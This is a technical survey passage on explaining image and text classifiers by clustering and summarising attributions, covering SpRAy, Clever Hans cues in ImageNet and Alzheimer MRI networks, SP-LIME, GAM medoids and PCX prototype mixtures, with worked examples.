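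When the researchers clustered the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates one main cluster. The same happened when they clustered the horse pictures themselves. That clustering grouped the pictures by colour and composition, and the tag covers too few pixels to affect either much, so clustering the data alone would not have exposed the tag. The network's heatmaps also show that a model need not rely on a cue just because it is in the training data.

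Two experiments on individual pictures tested whether the tag affected the output. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it a horse. These experiments are stronger evidence than the clusters because they changed only the suspected cue. They don't show that SpRAy can find unknown cues, since the researchers had already noticed the tag while inspecting heatmaps by hand.

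The heatmaps show that only the Fisher-vector classifier used hurdles to recognise horses. The neural network relied on the horse and the rider's knees. Accuracy alone would have suggested that both used hurdles, because both found horses more reliably in pictures that contained them. Those pictures often show a horse head-on in mid-jump, and the network did well on such tall, narrow views.

SpRAy can also rank categories by how sharply their heatmaps divide into groups. The researchers sorted the twenty categories by their second eigenvalue, where a low value suggests nearly separate groups. Horses came first for the Fisher-vector classifier and sixth for the neural network. Boats came second for the Fisher-vector classifier, which recognised them by the water around and below them. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the label, because they covered some of the water.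 The classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### The aeroplanes

The neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. One small cluster consisted of pictures in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. These pictures showed the padding strategy that the researchers had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the aeroplane case is better evidence than the horse case that SpRAy can reveal something new.

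The padding repeated the pixels at each picture's edge, which gave aeroplanes in flight smooth strips of sky above and below the photograph. The original aeroplane pictures also form two groups, planes against blue sky and planes on the ground, so a cluster of blue-sky pictures would not have been surprising. The heatmaps were needed to show that the network was using the strips.

To test this, the researchers made the aeroplane pictures and all the others square in five other ways and compared their "aeroplane" scores with those for the original padding.

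| Way of making the picture square | Aeroplane pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the picture's content at the edge | Lower score | Lower score |
| Crop to the central square | Lower score | Lower score |
| Fill with sky blue | Slightly lower score | Higher score |
| Fill with one random colour | Lower score | Smaller effect than a fitting colour |
| Fill with random pixels | Largest drop | Lower score |

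The pattern fits the hypothesis that the network used a smooth border, especially a sky-coloured one, as evidence of an aeroplane. Borders of random pixels, which are not smooth, reduced the score most. The heatmap in the middle of those pictures stayed almost the same, so the drop came mainly from the border. A suitable border also raised the aeroplane score for pictures of other objects.

Constant padding also raised the "aeroplane" score more when it was above and below the picture than when it was at the sides. About 3,800 of the other pictures were padded above and below because they were wider than tall, and about 900 were padded at the sides. The difference in score agrees with the heatmaps, in which the top and bottom borders had far more relevance than the sides.

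The network used the border as a supporting cue. By the researchers' measurements, it relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves and could recognise them without the border. SpRAy had found a real flaw, but finding a cluster gives little indication of how much the network's accuracy depends on the strategy behind it.

### Phases of a game

The same procedure also works on video game play. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded a neural network playing two Atari games for about 95 seconds each and clustered the heatmaps for its chosen moves. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the heatmaps formed two or three groups that corresponded to stages of the game. The largest group covered the early part, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, after the network had dug a tunnel and sent the ball above the wall.

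The raw frames formed many more small groups, mostly runs of consecutive frames, because each frame differs slightly from the last as bricks disappear. The heatmaps gave less weight to these changes and more to the parts of the screen that mattered for the next move. In Video Pinball, the clearest division was between guiding the ball to a switch at the top right and sending it repeatedly over one at the top left.

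### A thousand categories

Lists of eigenvalues are easy to compare by eye for twenty categories, but hard to compare for ImageNet's thousand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) extends SpRAy with a score that ranks categories by how suspicious they are, so a person needs to inspect only the highest-ranked ones.

The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which the centres of clusters are furthest apart relative to the spread inside each cluster. In one dimension, if the clusters are {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the overall mean is 5 and the squared distances of the two centres from it add up to 40.5. The squared distances of the points from their own centres add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. For {0, 4} and {6, 10}, the same sums are 18 and 16, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. Anders and colleagues divided each category's heatmaps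 into clusters in several ways, scored each division and called the average score $\tau$. A high $\tau$ means that the category's heatmaps fall into sharply distinct groups.

They first tried the score on handwritten digits, where they could plant a cue themselves. For each of the ten digits, they coloured a fifth of its pictures and trained a separate network. They then coloured every picture in the validation set, so a network that relied on colour would mistake most digits for the one it had seen in colour.

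Six of the ten networks had a high $\tau$, and five of those six got fewer than 30% of the coloured digits right. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the cue, and SpRAy correctly showed no sign of it. SpRAy failed on the network for 8, which often mistook coloured digits for an 8 but had a $\tau$ close to 0. A high $\tau$ was a good warning in this experiment, but a network with a low $\tau$ could still be using the cue.

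The ImageNet results, for a VGG-16 network, were similar. The researchers looked by hand for suspicious cues in the twenty categories with the highest $\tau$, the twenty with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top twenty, $\tau$ strongly indicated which categories had such cues. In the other two samples it was little better than chance, and a few of the lowest-ranked categories also had suspicious cues. The researchers decided what counted as suspicious, so the result measures how well $\tau$ agrees with their judgement.

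The cues they found include the following:

| Category | Cue in the cluster |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, at the same angle on a white background, with different patterns |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
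| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |

A person still has to judge the clusters, because a cluster can stand out simply by containing a distinct but legitimate kind of picture. For swimming trunks, the two clusters that stood out most contained ordinary pictures of trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32.

They also ran SpRAy on the relevance of hidden layers instead of pixels. Simple cues with a consistent appearance and position, such as the laptop lid and the mountain bike border, stood out most in the pixel heatmaps. The score for the swimming trunks was highest at a hidden layer.

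Another experiment, by Anders and colleagues, suggests that explanations can help find cues that a network's activations don't reveal. They tested an existing method for detecting backdoors, which are cues that an attacker plants during training. The method looks for outliers in the activations without explaining any prediction. The researchers put a small grey patch on some pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In the backdoor version, they put it on pictures from other categories and relabelled them as aeroplanes, and the method detected these pictures perfectly. In the Clever Hans version, they put it on a quarter of the real aeroplane pictures, and the method did hardly better than guessing. A picture with a Clever Hans cue still contains a real aeroplane, so its activations are not unusual. However, the two networks were only 49% and 47% accurate, and the researchers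 did not run SpRAy on the same pictures.

They then corrected the ImageNet network in two ways. The first was to add the cue to pictures from other categories and continue training, so that the cue no longer indicated a single category. The second, which needed no training, was to insert a step at one layer that replaced the part of the activations representing the cue with that part's average over pictures without the cue.

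### Brain scans

More recent work has applied SpRAy to medical images, where a cue introduced by image processing can be mistaken for a sign of disease. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using MRI scans of the head. Researchers usually prepare such scans by skull-stripping, which deletes everything outside the brain. Networks trained on skull-stripped scans tend to be more accurate, and the team wanted to know what these networks had learned.

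The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used American collection. The team selected 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared each scan in eight ways, with or without the skull and with either the original brightness values or one of three black-and-white versions. A black-and-white version marks each point as above or below a brightness threshold, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps outlines. The team trained the same small network on each of the eight versions up to 30 times, using ten divisions of the data and three random starting points, and never put one person's scans in both the training and test data.

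They also tested the networks on Austrian scans that had played no part in training. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Scan version | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, skull-stripped | Austria, with skull | Austria, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71 | 82 | 72 | 73 |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 63 | 78 | 53 | 58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73 | 80 | 52 | 52 |
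| Black and white, highest threshold | 78 | 82 | 70 | 68 |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, and removing the grey and white contrast from the stripped scans lowered it by at most four. The networks could therefore do almost as well from shape alone. In the LRP heatmaps, most of the relevance was at the edge of the tissue. The average heatmaps for stripped scans with and without the contrast had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58, compared with only 0.08 to 0.23 between stripped and unstripped scans.

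The advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared on the Austrian scans. The team found that stripping had introduced a systematic difference in measured brain volume between the two collections, which was absent from the unstripped scans. This difference plausibly caused the drop, though other differences between the collections could have contributed.

Whether the brain's outline counts as a Clever Hans cue is debatable. Brain tissue shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors measure its volume for that reason, so a network that relies on volume is using medically relevant information. But the network gets the volume from a sharp edge that the skull-stripping software creates, and that edge can shift when the scans come from somewhere else.

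Tinauer and colleagues used SpRAy as a supporting analysis. They reduced the heatmaps to a resolution of 2 millimetres, clustered them and used the eigengap to choose the number of groups. Of the three networks they compared in detail, only the one trained on unstripped scans with the highest threshold had groups that matched the division into patients and healthy people. One of its three groups had relevance in the skull, an unexpected place for a sign of Alzheimer's disease. Like the aeroplane border, this group is a lead, which could be followed up by changing the skull region and measuring the network's output. The claim that the networks rely on shape rests mainly on the black-and-white scans, which would support it without any clustering.

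A related paper shows how much the groups can depend on the way researchers line up the heatmaps. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, used a different type of scan that reflects the amount of iron in the brain, with 226 scans from patients and 226 from healthy people. They compared three networks:

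| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unprocessed scans | 64% |
| Skull-stripped scans | 77% |
| Unprocessed scans, with a training penalty for relevance outside the brain | 76% |

The second and third networks were about equally accurate, but their heatmaps formed different groups. The team clustered the heatmaps twice, once in each person's own anatomy and once after warping them to a standard brain. For the network trained on skull-stripped scans, several groups in the original anatomy reflected the shape and size of the brain mask, and these groups merged after warping. For the network with the penalty, the warped heatmaps divided roughly into patients and healthy people, but the unwarped ones did not.

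Warping makes each grid cell correspond to the same part of the brain in everyone, which helps to reveal strategies that depend on anatomy. It also removes differences in size and position, which a network would use if it relied on the mask. Neither set of groups is correct in general, but it makes sense to cluster the heatmaps before warping to look for a processing artefact, and after warping to find out which brain regions the network uses.

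## Choosing real examples as representatives

A cluster can contain hundreds of explanations, so a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones to show. In SpRAy, a person chooses by eye. The choice depends on whether the representatives should be typical, meaning close to many other explanations, or should each add something the others lack. These aims can favour different examples, because typical examples often resemble one another and an unusual example may represent only one prediction.

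### Covering as many features as possible

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed a selection method for the second aim in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which also introduced LIME, an attribution method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. To explain the prediction for a text, LIME deletes random words many times, records the model's output for each shortened version and fits a linear model to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. The linear model is limited to a few words, and its weights are their relevance scores.

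The same paper introduced SP-LIME, which chooses the explanations a person should read. The person sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to look at. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute score of word $j$ in explanation $i$. The importance of a word across the dataset is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

and the feature coverage of a chosen set $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

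$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

SP-LIME looks for the set of $B$ explanations with the highest feature coverage. Here are four invented explanations from a model that detects complaints in product reviews:

| Explanation | "refund" | "broken" | "late" | "rude" | Feature coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
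| 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | |
| Importance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

At each step, the greedy algorithm adds the explanation that raises feature coverage most. Explanations 1 and 2 tie at 7. If the algorithm takes explanation 1, explanation 2 would then add nothing, because its words are already covered. Explanation 3 would add 2 for "late", and explanation 4 would add 3 for "late" and "rude". With a budget of two, the algorithm therefore picks explanations 1 and 4, which cover all four words.

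Checking every possible set is impractical for large datasets, but greedy selection always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage for a set of the same size. This holds because feature coverage is submodular, which means that the gain from adding a given explanation never increases as the set grows. Explanation 3 adds 6 to an empty set, 2 after explanation 1, and nothing after 1 and 4. The bound is higher for small sets. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives it as $1 - ((k-1)/k)^k$ for $k$ picks, which is 75% for two.

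The guarantee applies only to feature coverage, which leaves out things a reader might want to know. Any score above zero covers a word completely, so explanation 4 beat explanation 3 even though "late" scored only 1 in explanation 4. The two picks don't show that the model sometimes combines "refund" with "late". Absolute scores also don't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

SP-LIME also doesn't report how many predictions each pick represents. Suppose the dataset contains explanations 1, 2 and 3 ten times each and explanation 4 once. The importances become 12.6, 9.5, 5.6 and 1, and SP-LIME still picks explanations 1 and 4. The two picks look equally important, although explanation 4 describes only one of the 31 reviews. The ten reviews that combine "refund" with "late" have no representative. Ibrahim and colleagues made the same criticism of SP-LIME when they introduced GAM,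 a method based on feature rankings.

SP-LIME also needs features that mean the same thing in every input. Words do, but a patch in one photograph doesn't correspond to any patch in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left images to future work. Concept relevance vectors would meet this requirement.

### Do the picks help people?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned from the original posts, including headers and authors' names that would not help it classify other texts. The researchers had removed many such words from the other's training data. The first classifier was more accurate on posts from the original collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%), so its test accuracy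 was misleading.

Each participant saw six explanations, each of up to six words, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Most chose correctly even with randomly selected documents, but SP-LIME's selection improved the results considerably.

In a second experiment, participants marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people did this first, five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the websites rose more when SP-LIME selected the documents than when they were selected at random. Over each sequence of three rounds, participants removed about 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection. Each sequence took just under eleven minutes of work.

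These experiments compared deliberate selection only with random selection, so they support choosing explanations deliberately but don't show that covering features works better than choosing typical examples. A third, widely cited experiment used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, up from 12. But the students saw a fixed set of ten pictures, so the experiment tested the explanations and not SP-LIME's way of choosing them.

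### A problem with the importance formula

SP-LIME picks examples using importance scores, which van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested separately in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They ranked words by importance, deleted them from each text in that order and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They tested one neural network that classified the sentiment of short reviews and another that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Deleting words in SP-LIME's order lowered the probability only slightly more than deleting random words. The first few deletions, which should matter most, had no more effect than random ones.

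The formula adds up a word's scores over every explanation in which it appears, which favours common words. If "the" has a score of 0.01 in each of 900 explanations, its importance is √9 = 3. If "refund" has a score of 0.5 in each of eight, its importance is √4 = 2. Averaging each word's scores over those explanations instead reverses the order, giving 0.5 for "refund" and 0.01 for "the".

Van der Linden and colleagues tried this average and a second alternative, which reduces the importance of words whose scores are spread over many classes. Both clearly beat the original formula. The average worked slightly better for sentiment, and the second alternative worked better for the 20 topics. An average can understate the importance of a word that matters greatly for one topic and little for the others.

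Their test ranked words but did not rerun SP-LIME's selection, so it doesn't contradict the gains that Ribeiro and colleagues measured. However, it means that high feature coverage may partly reflect common words with little influence on the model.

### Counting the predictions behind each pick

Seppäläinen and colleagues' method, ExplainReduce, provides the counts that SP-LIME lacks. It treats each explanation as a small model that can make predictions for other inputs. An explanation accounts for an input if its prediction is within a chosen tolerance of the original model's. One version of the method greedily picks the explanations that together account for the largest share of inputs. It then assigns every input to the pick that fits it best, so the number of inputs each pick represents is known.

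The method was tested on twelve tabular datasets. On the datasets with detailed accuracy plots, five explanations approximated the original model about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. On a dataset of census records, a version that balanced accuracy against the share of inputs covered did as well as or better than SP-LIME on both measures. The method requires explanations that can make predictions, as LIME's linear models can. An LRP heatmap only divides up one input's score among its features, so it would first have to be converted into such a model.

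Counting also shows how much of a model's behaviour a short list leaves out. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found in experiments that ten or fewer explanations, out of thousands of candidates, could account for every image in a behaviour. Most candidates applied to only a few images each.

### Medoids

GAM pursues the first aim, typicality. It represents each group by its medoid, the member whose total distance to the other members is smallest. Since the method needs only distances between explanations, it can use the rank distances described earlier.

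The algorithm starts with $K$ randomly chosen explanations as medoids and assigns every explanation to the nearest one. In each group, the member with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new medoid. The algorithm repeats both steps until the groups stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Searching through all the members of each group is slow for large datasets.

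To choose $K$, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups. If $a$ is an explanation's average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An explanation with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ has a score of 0.75, and a score near 0 means the explanation lies between two groups. Researchers run the clustering for several values of $K$ and prefer the one with the highest average score. For a network that classified iris flowers, the average was 0.65 for two groups, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the three species, except for one flower. Unlike the eigengap, the silhouette score can't indicate a single group, because $b$ requires a second one.

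Ibrahim and colleagues checked GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A determined the right answer for half of the examples, and only B did for the other half. They trained a small network, explained 2,000 predictions with LIME and obtained two groups:

| Group | Size | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 953 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1,047 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Averaging the two medoids, weighted by group size, gives about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B. That average suggests a network that always uses both features about equally, which describes neither group. In a second test, A was the useful feature for 75% of the examples and B for 25%. GAM found groups of 72% and 28%, with weights of 0.94 for A and 0.06 for B in the larger group, and 0.13 for A and 0.87 for B in the smaller.

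The test is easier than it looks, however, because two features can have only two orders, and GAM's rank distance between explanations with the same order is zero. The explanations therefore fall into exactly two groups whatever their weights, and the silhouette score has to favour $K = 2$. Any member of a group could have been its medoid, since all are equally central. The test mainly confirms that LIME ranked the right feature first about as often as it should have.

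Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, failed on the same data. GAM used its attributions to produce groups of 610 and 1,390, although A and B each mattered for half of the examples. Integrated Gradients compares each input with a neutral baseline, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the group sizes very sensitive to the choice of baseline. DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline, gave unstable group sizes and weights. The medoid is a real explanation from the data, but its accuracy depends on the attribution method that produced it.

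The choice of attribution method also affected a more realistic example, in which a network with about 99% accuracy classified mushrooms as poisonous or harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues explained 1,000 predictions with three methods and asked for three groups each time:

| Attribution method | What distinguished the groups |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Spore colour was the top feature for 54% of mushrooms, and odour for the rest |
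| Integrated Gradients | The mushroom's population type was among the top five features for 74% |
| LIME | The top five features were similar in all three groups |

The methods identified largely the same features as important. With DeepLIFT, for example, the groups shared about eight of their top ten features. But the methods divided the mushrooms into groups differently, and this grouping is what GAM adds to an ordinary ranking of features. In another version of the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues report different DeepLIFT groups for the same experiment. Two groups with similar top features contain 85% of the mushrooms, and in a third the shape of the stalk's root mattered slightly more. A different baseline could explain the change.

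In a test of GAM's summaries on credit data with three added noise features, 94% of responses correctly marked the noise as least important, though participants only had to find the shortest bars in a chart. When 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with SP-LIME, their votes split almost equally among GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

### Combining typicality and variety

Two medoids from different groups may highlight the same features. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, tried to make prototypes more varied by adding feature importance to the medoid objective. The usual objective adds up each example's distance to its nearest prototype, and the algorithm looks for the prototypes that minimise the total. Their version is

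$$f(P) = \sum_i \min_{p \in P}\left(d(x_i, p) + \beta \sum_l \phi_l(x_i)\,\phi_l(p)\right)$$

where $\phi_l$ is the importance of feature $l$ for the model's prediction and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The product is one of three ways they tried of comparing importances.

With a positive $\beta$, this term penalises a prototype for relying on the same features as the examples it represents. If an example has importances of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.68β for a prototype with the same values and 0.32β for one with 0.2 and 0.8. The formula doesn't compare prototypes with each other, so any variety among them arises indirectly. The term could also favour prototypes whose predictions depend on different features from those of the examples around them.

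Karolczak and Stefanowski tested the method on random forests, which combine many decision trees, and not on neural networks. The distance $d$ depended on how often two examples ended up in the same leaf of a tree. They measured fidelity as the share of held-out examples for which the nearest prototype's class matched the forest's prediction. The experiments covered six tabular datasets, three selection algorithms and two ways of calculating importance, which makes 36 comparisons with the unchanged objective:

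| Selection algorithm | Fidelity rose | Unchanged | Fidelity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-KM (same number of prototypes for each class) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| SM-A (adds whichever prototype improves the objective most) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A-PETE (chooses the number of prototypes itself) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 15 |

The paper concludes that the new term maintains or sometimes raises fidelity, and reports a positive trend that misses the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.068). The counts support that conclusion for G-KM but not for the other two algorithms. On an apple-quality dataset, SM-A's fidelity fell from 0.787 to 0.611 with one importance method and rose to 0.846 with the other. The scores also come from the settings with the highest fidelity on the test data, and the new objective has more settings to adjust.

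The new term made the prototypes more varied. On a diabetes dataset, no prototype had age among its important features until the researchers added the term. Whether the added variety helps people understand the model is still untested, as Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge.

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, tested varied examples with people, using predictions for time series such as share prices. Their algorithm scores segments of a series for importance, for example by how suddenly the trend changes. It then chooses among the highest-scoring segments, each time adding the one that differs most from those already chosen. They compared it with ProtoDash, which picks examples that represent the data as a whole. Neither method groups explanations, but the comparison is relevant to the choice between typical and varied examples.

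In the study, 103 participants saw six examples of a simple model's share-price predictions and then had to recognise that model's predictions among three options. They answered 77% of the questions correctly with the varied examples and 68% with ProtoDash's, while guessing would give 33%. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Three intensive-care clinicians also reviewed summaries of a heart-rate model. They found most of ProtoDash's examples individually useful but repetitive, and one said that an uneventful example could be informative too. The algorithm can include such examples on request.

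### Mean, medoid and coverage pick

The 31 product reviews show how much the choice of representative matters. The table below compares a single mean with two medoids chosen by Euclidean distance and with two SP-LIME picks.

| Representative | Result for the 31 reviews | What a reader learns | What a reader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | "refund" 5.2, "broken" 2.9, "late" 1.0, "rude" 0.03 | The average weight of every word | No review combines the words in this way |
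| Two medoids | Explanation 3, and either 1 or 2 | The common combinations, with groups of 11 and 20 reviews | The one review that used "rude", which is in the group of 11 |
| Two SP-LIME picks | Explanation 4, and either 1 or 2 | Every word that affected an output | How common each pick is, and the combination of "refund" and "late" |

The mean does badly here because it covers all the reviews at once. Inside the group of 20, it would be 5.5 for "refund" and 4.5 for "broken", which is close to every member. A mean within a tight group also smooths out errors in individual explanations, whereas a medoid keeps the errors of the one explanation chosen. Averaging is riskiest over the whole dataset, which is how many common tools do it. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting scores as makeshift, because the underlying methods explain individual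 predictions.

Unlike a mean, a medoid or a coverage pick belongs to a real input, so a researcher can open the review, delete "refund" and see whether the output changes. Medoids with group sizes are better for estimating how often a model uses each strategy, while SP-LIME is better for finding rare cues, provided that someone checks how many predictions each pick represents.

A medoid reported with its group's size still doesn't show how closely the other members resemble it. A mixture model adds this information by giving each group a spread as well as a centre.

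## Describing concept use with mixture models

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX; Dreyer et al., 2023 preprint, 2024 computer vision workshop) describes each class of an image classifier as a few overlapping clouds of concept relevance vectors. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, and its spread shows how much the predictions around that prototype vary. The spread helps in judging new predictions, because a deviation that is ordinary in a loose cloud can be very unusual in a tight one.

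### Fitting the clouds

PCX starts with the normalised concept relevance vector $\nu$ of every training image in a class. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to these vectors, which is a description of data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. For class $k$, the density at any point $\nu$ is

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, p_i^k(\nu)$$

where $\lambda_i^k$ is the weight of cloud $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Each cloud has the density

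$$p_i^k(\nu) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}\det(\Sigma_i^k)^{1/2}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\nu-\mu_i^k)^\top(\Sigma_i^k)^{-1}(\nu-\mu_i^k)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of concepts and $\mu_i^k$ is the centre. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how much each concept's relevance varies and which concepts vary together. The exponent lowers the density as $\nu$ moves away from the centre, and lowers it faster in directions where the cloud is narrow. The fraction in front makes a narrow cloud denser at its centre than a wide one, because the same total probability is spread over less space.

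A person chooses the number of clouds, and k-means supplies the starting centres. The usual fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, then repeats two steps until the fit stops improving. It first calculates each cloud's share of each vector by dividing that cloud's weighted density at the vector by the total density there. It then recalculates each cloud's weight, centre and covariance from all the vectors, counting each vector in proportion to the cloud's share of it. A vector halfway between two clouds therefore influences both, whereas k-means would assign it entirely to one.

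A covariance matrix for 512 channels contains 131,328 distinct numbers, so the estimate becomes unstable when a class has few images. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for recovering concepts from a model's activations, includes a mixture model that needs fewer numbers because each component varies mainly along a few directions. Describing ten directions across 512 channels takes 5,120 numbers. PCX would have to apply the same idea to relevances rather than activations.

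The centre of a cloud is an average, so its vector may not exactly match that of any training image. PCX therefore illustrates each prototype with the nearest training image. Dreyer and colleagues usually display the six nearest images, the most relevant concepts and the number of training images closer to this prototype than to any other.

### Assigning a new prediction

PCX can compare a new prediction with a whole class or with a single prototype. The score for class $k$ is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the mixture density:

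$$L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$$

To find the most similar prototype, PCX looks for the individual cloud with the highest density at $\nu$:

$$\rho^*(\nu) = \operatorname{argmax}_{k,i}\, \log p_i^k(\nu)$$

A made-up example of a flamingo class with three concepts and two prototypes shows why the spread matters. The "varied" prototype represents flamingos photographed in many settings. The "wading" prototype represents flamingos standing in water, whose relevance vectors are all very similar.

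| | Feather | Red | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Centre of "varied" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spread of "varied" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Centre of "wading" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spread of "wading" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The new prediction is a Euclidean distance of 0.37 from the centre of "varied" and 0.14 from the centre of "wading", so by this measure it belongs with the wading flamingos.

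The likelihood gives the opposite answer. If the concepts vary independently and $\sigma_c$ is the spread of concept $c$, the log-density of a cloud simplifies to

$$\log p_i(\nu) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_c\left(\frac{\nu_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right)^2 - \sum_c \ln\sigma_c - \frac{3}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The new prediction is one spread away from the centre of "varied" in each concept, so the squared distances add up to 3. It matches the centre of "wading" in feather but is about 3.3 spreads away in both red and water, so the squared distances add up to 22.2.

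| Prototype | Term for distance | Term for size of cloud | Constant | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | −1.50 | 5.12 | −2.76 | 0.86 |
| Wading | −11.11 | 10.01 | −2.76 | −3.86 |

The density of "varied" is about 110 times higher at this point, so PCX assigns the prediction to it. The example is slightly idealised, since relevances that add up to 1 can't vary completely independently. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same effect in networks with built-in Gaussian prototypes, where a prototype with a very small covariance barely responds unless an input almost matches its mean.

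Dreyer and colleagues also consider the Mahalanobis distance, which in this example is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 1.7 for "varied" and 4.7 for "wading", so it leads to the same choice as the likelihood. The two can disagree, however, because the Mahalanobis distance doesn't account for the size of the cloud. A prediction of (0.4, 0.15, 0.45) is at a distance of 2.0 from "varied" and 2.4 from "wading", but its log-density is 0.4 under "varied" and 4.5 under "wading". The likelihood therefore favours "wading", whose predictions are packed much more densely around that point.

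The assignment rule also leaves out the weights $\lambda$, although the class score includes them. If 199 of every 200 flamingo pictures belonged to "wading", the original prediction would more probably have come from that cloud, despite the cloud's low density at that point. PCX would still assign it to "varied". This helps rare strategies show up, but it means the assignment measures resemblance rather than identifying the most probable source.

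A log-likelihood has no fixed scale, so a value of 0.86 doesn't indicate whether a prediction is normal. Dreyer and colleagues compare it with the scores of training images from the same class. Someone who wants an automatic warning still has to choose a threshold.

### Which concepts differ

Once PCX has found the closest prototype, it subtracts the prototype from the prediction:

$$\Delta_i^k(\nu) = \nu - \mu_i^k$$

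A positive entry marks a concept the network used more than usual, and a negative entry one it used less. For the invented flamingo and "varied", the differences are −0.1 for feather, −0.2 for red and +0.3 for water.

Dreyer and colleagues give a real flamingo as an example, with a class likelihood slightly below normal:

| Concept | Share of relevance in the prediction | Share in the prototype | Difference |
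|---|---|---|---|
| Feather | 4.6% | 4.3% | +0.3 |
| Water | 4.3% | 2.3% | +2.0 |
| Red colour | 1.3% | 4.3% | −3.0 |

The network relied on feathers about as much as usual, but more on water and much less on red. An ordinary concept explanation would have listed the same three concepts without showing that the low value for red was unusual.

Raw differences can still mislead because they don't account for the spread. In the invented example, the largest difference from "varied" is +0.3 for water, which is unremarkable because it is only one spread. The differences from "wading" are at most 0.1 but are large enough to rule that prototype out. Dividing each difference by its spread would correct for this.

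Some predictions are unusual only in how they combine concepts. Suppose feather and red each have a spread of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.8. If both are 0.1 above the centre, the exponent's sum (the squared Mahalanobis distance) is 1.1. If feather is 0.1 above and red is 0.1 below, the sum is 10, although each concept deviates by the same amount. Splitting the sum into terms for single concepts and terms for pairs can show a user which combination made a prediction unusual.

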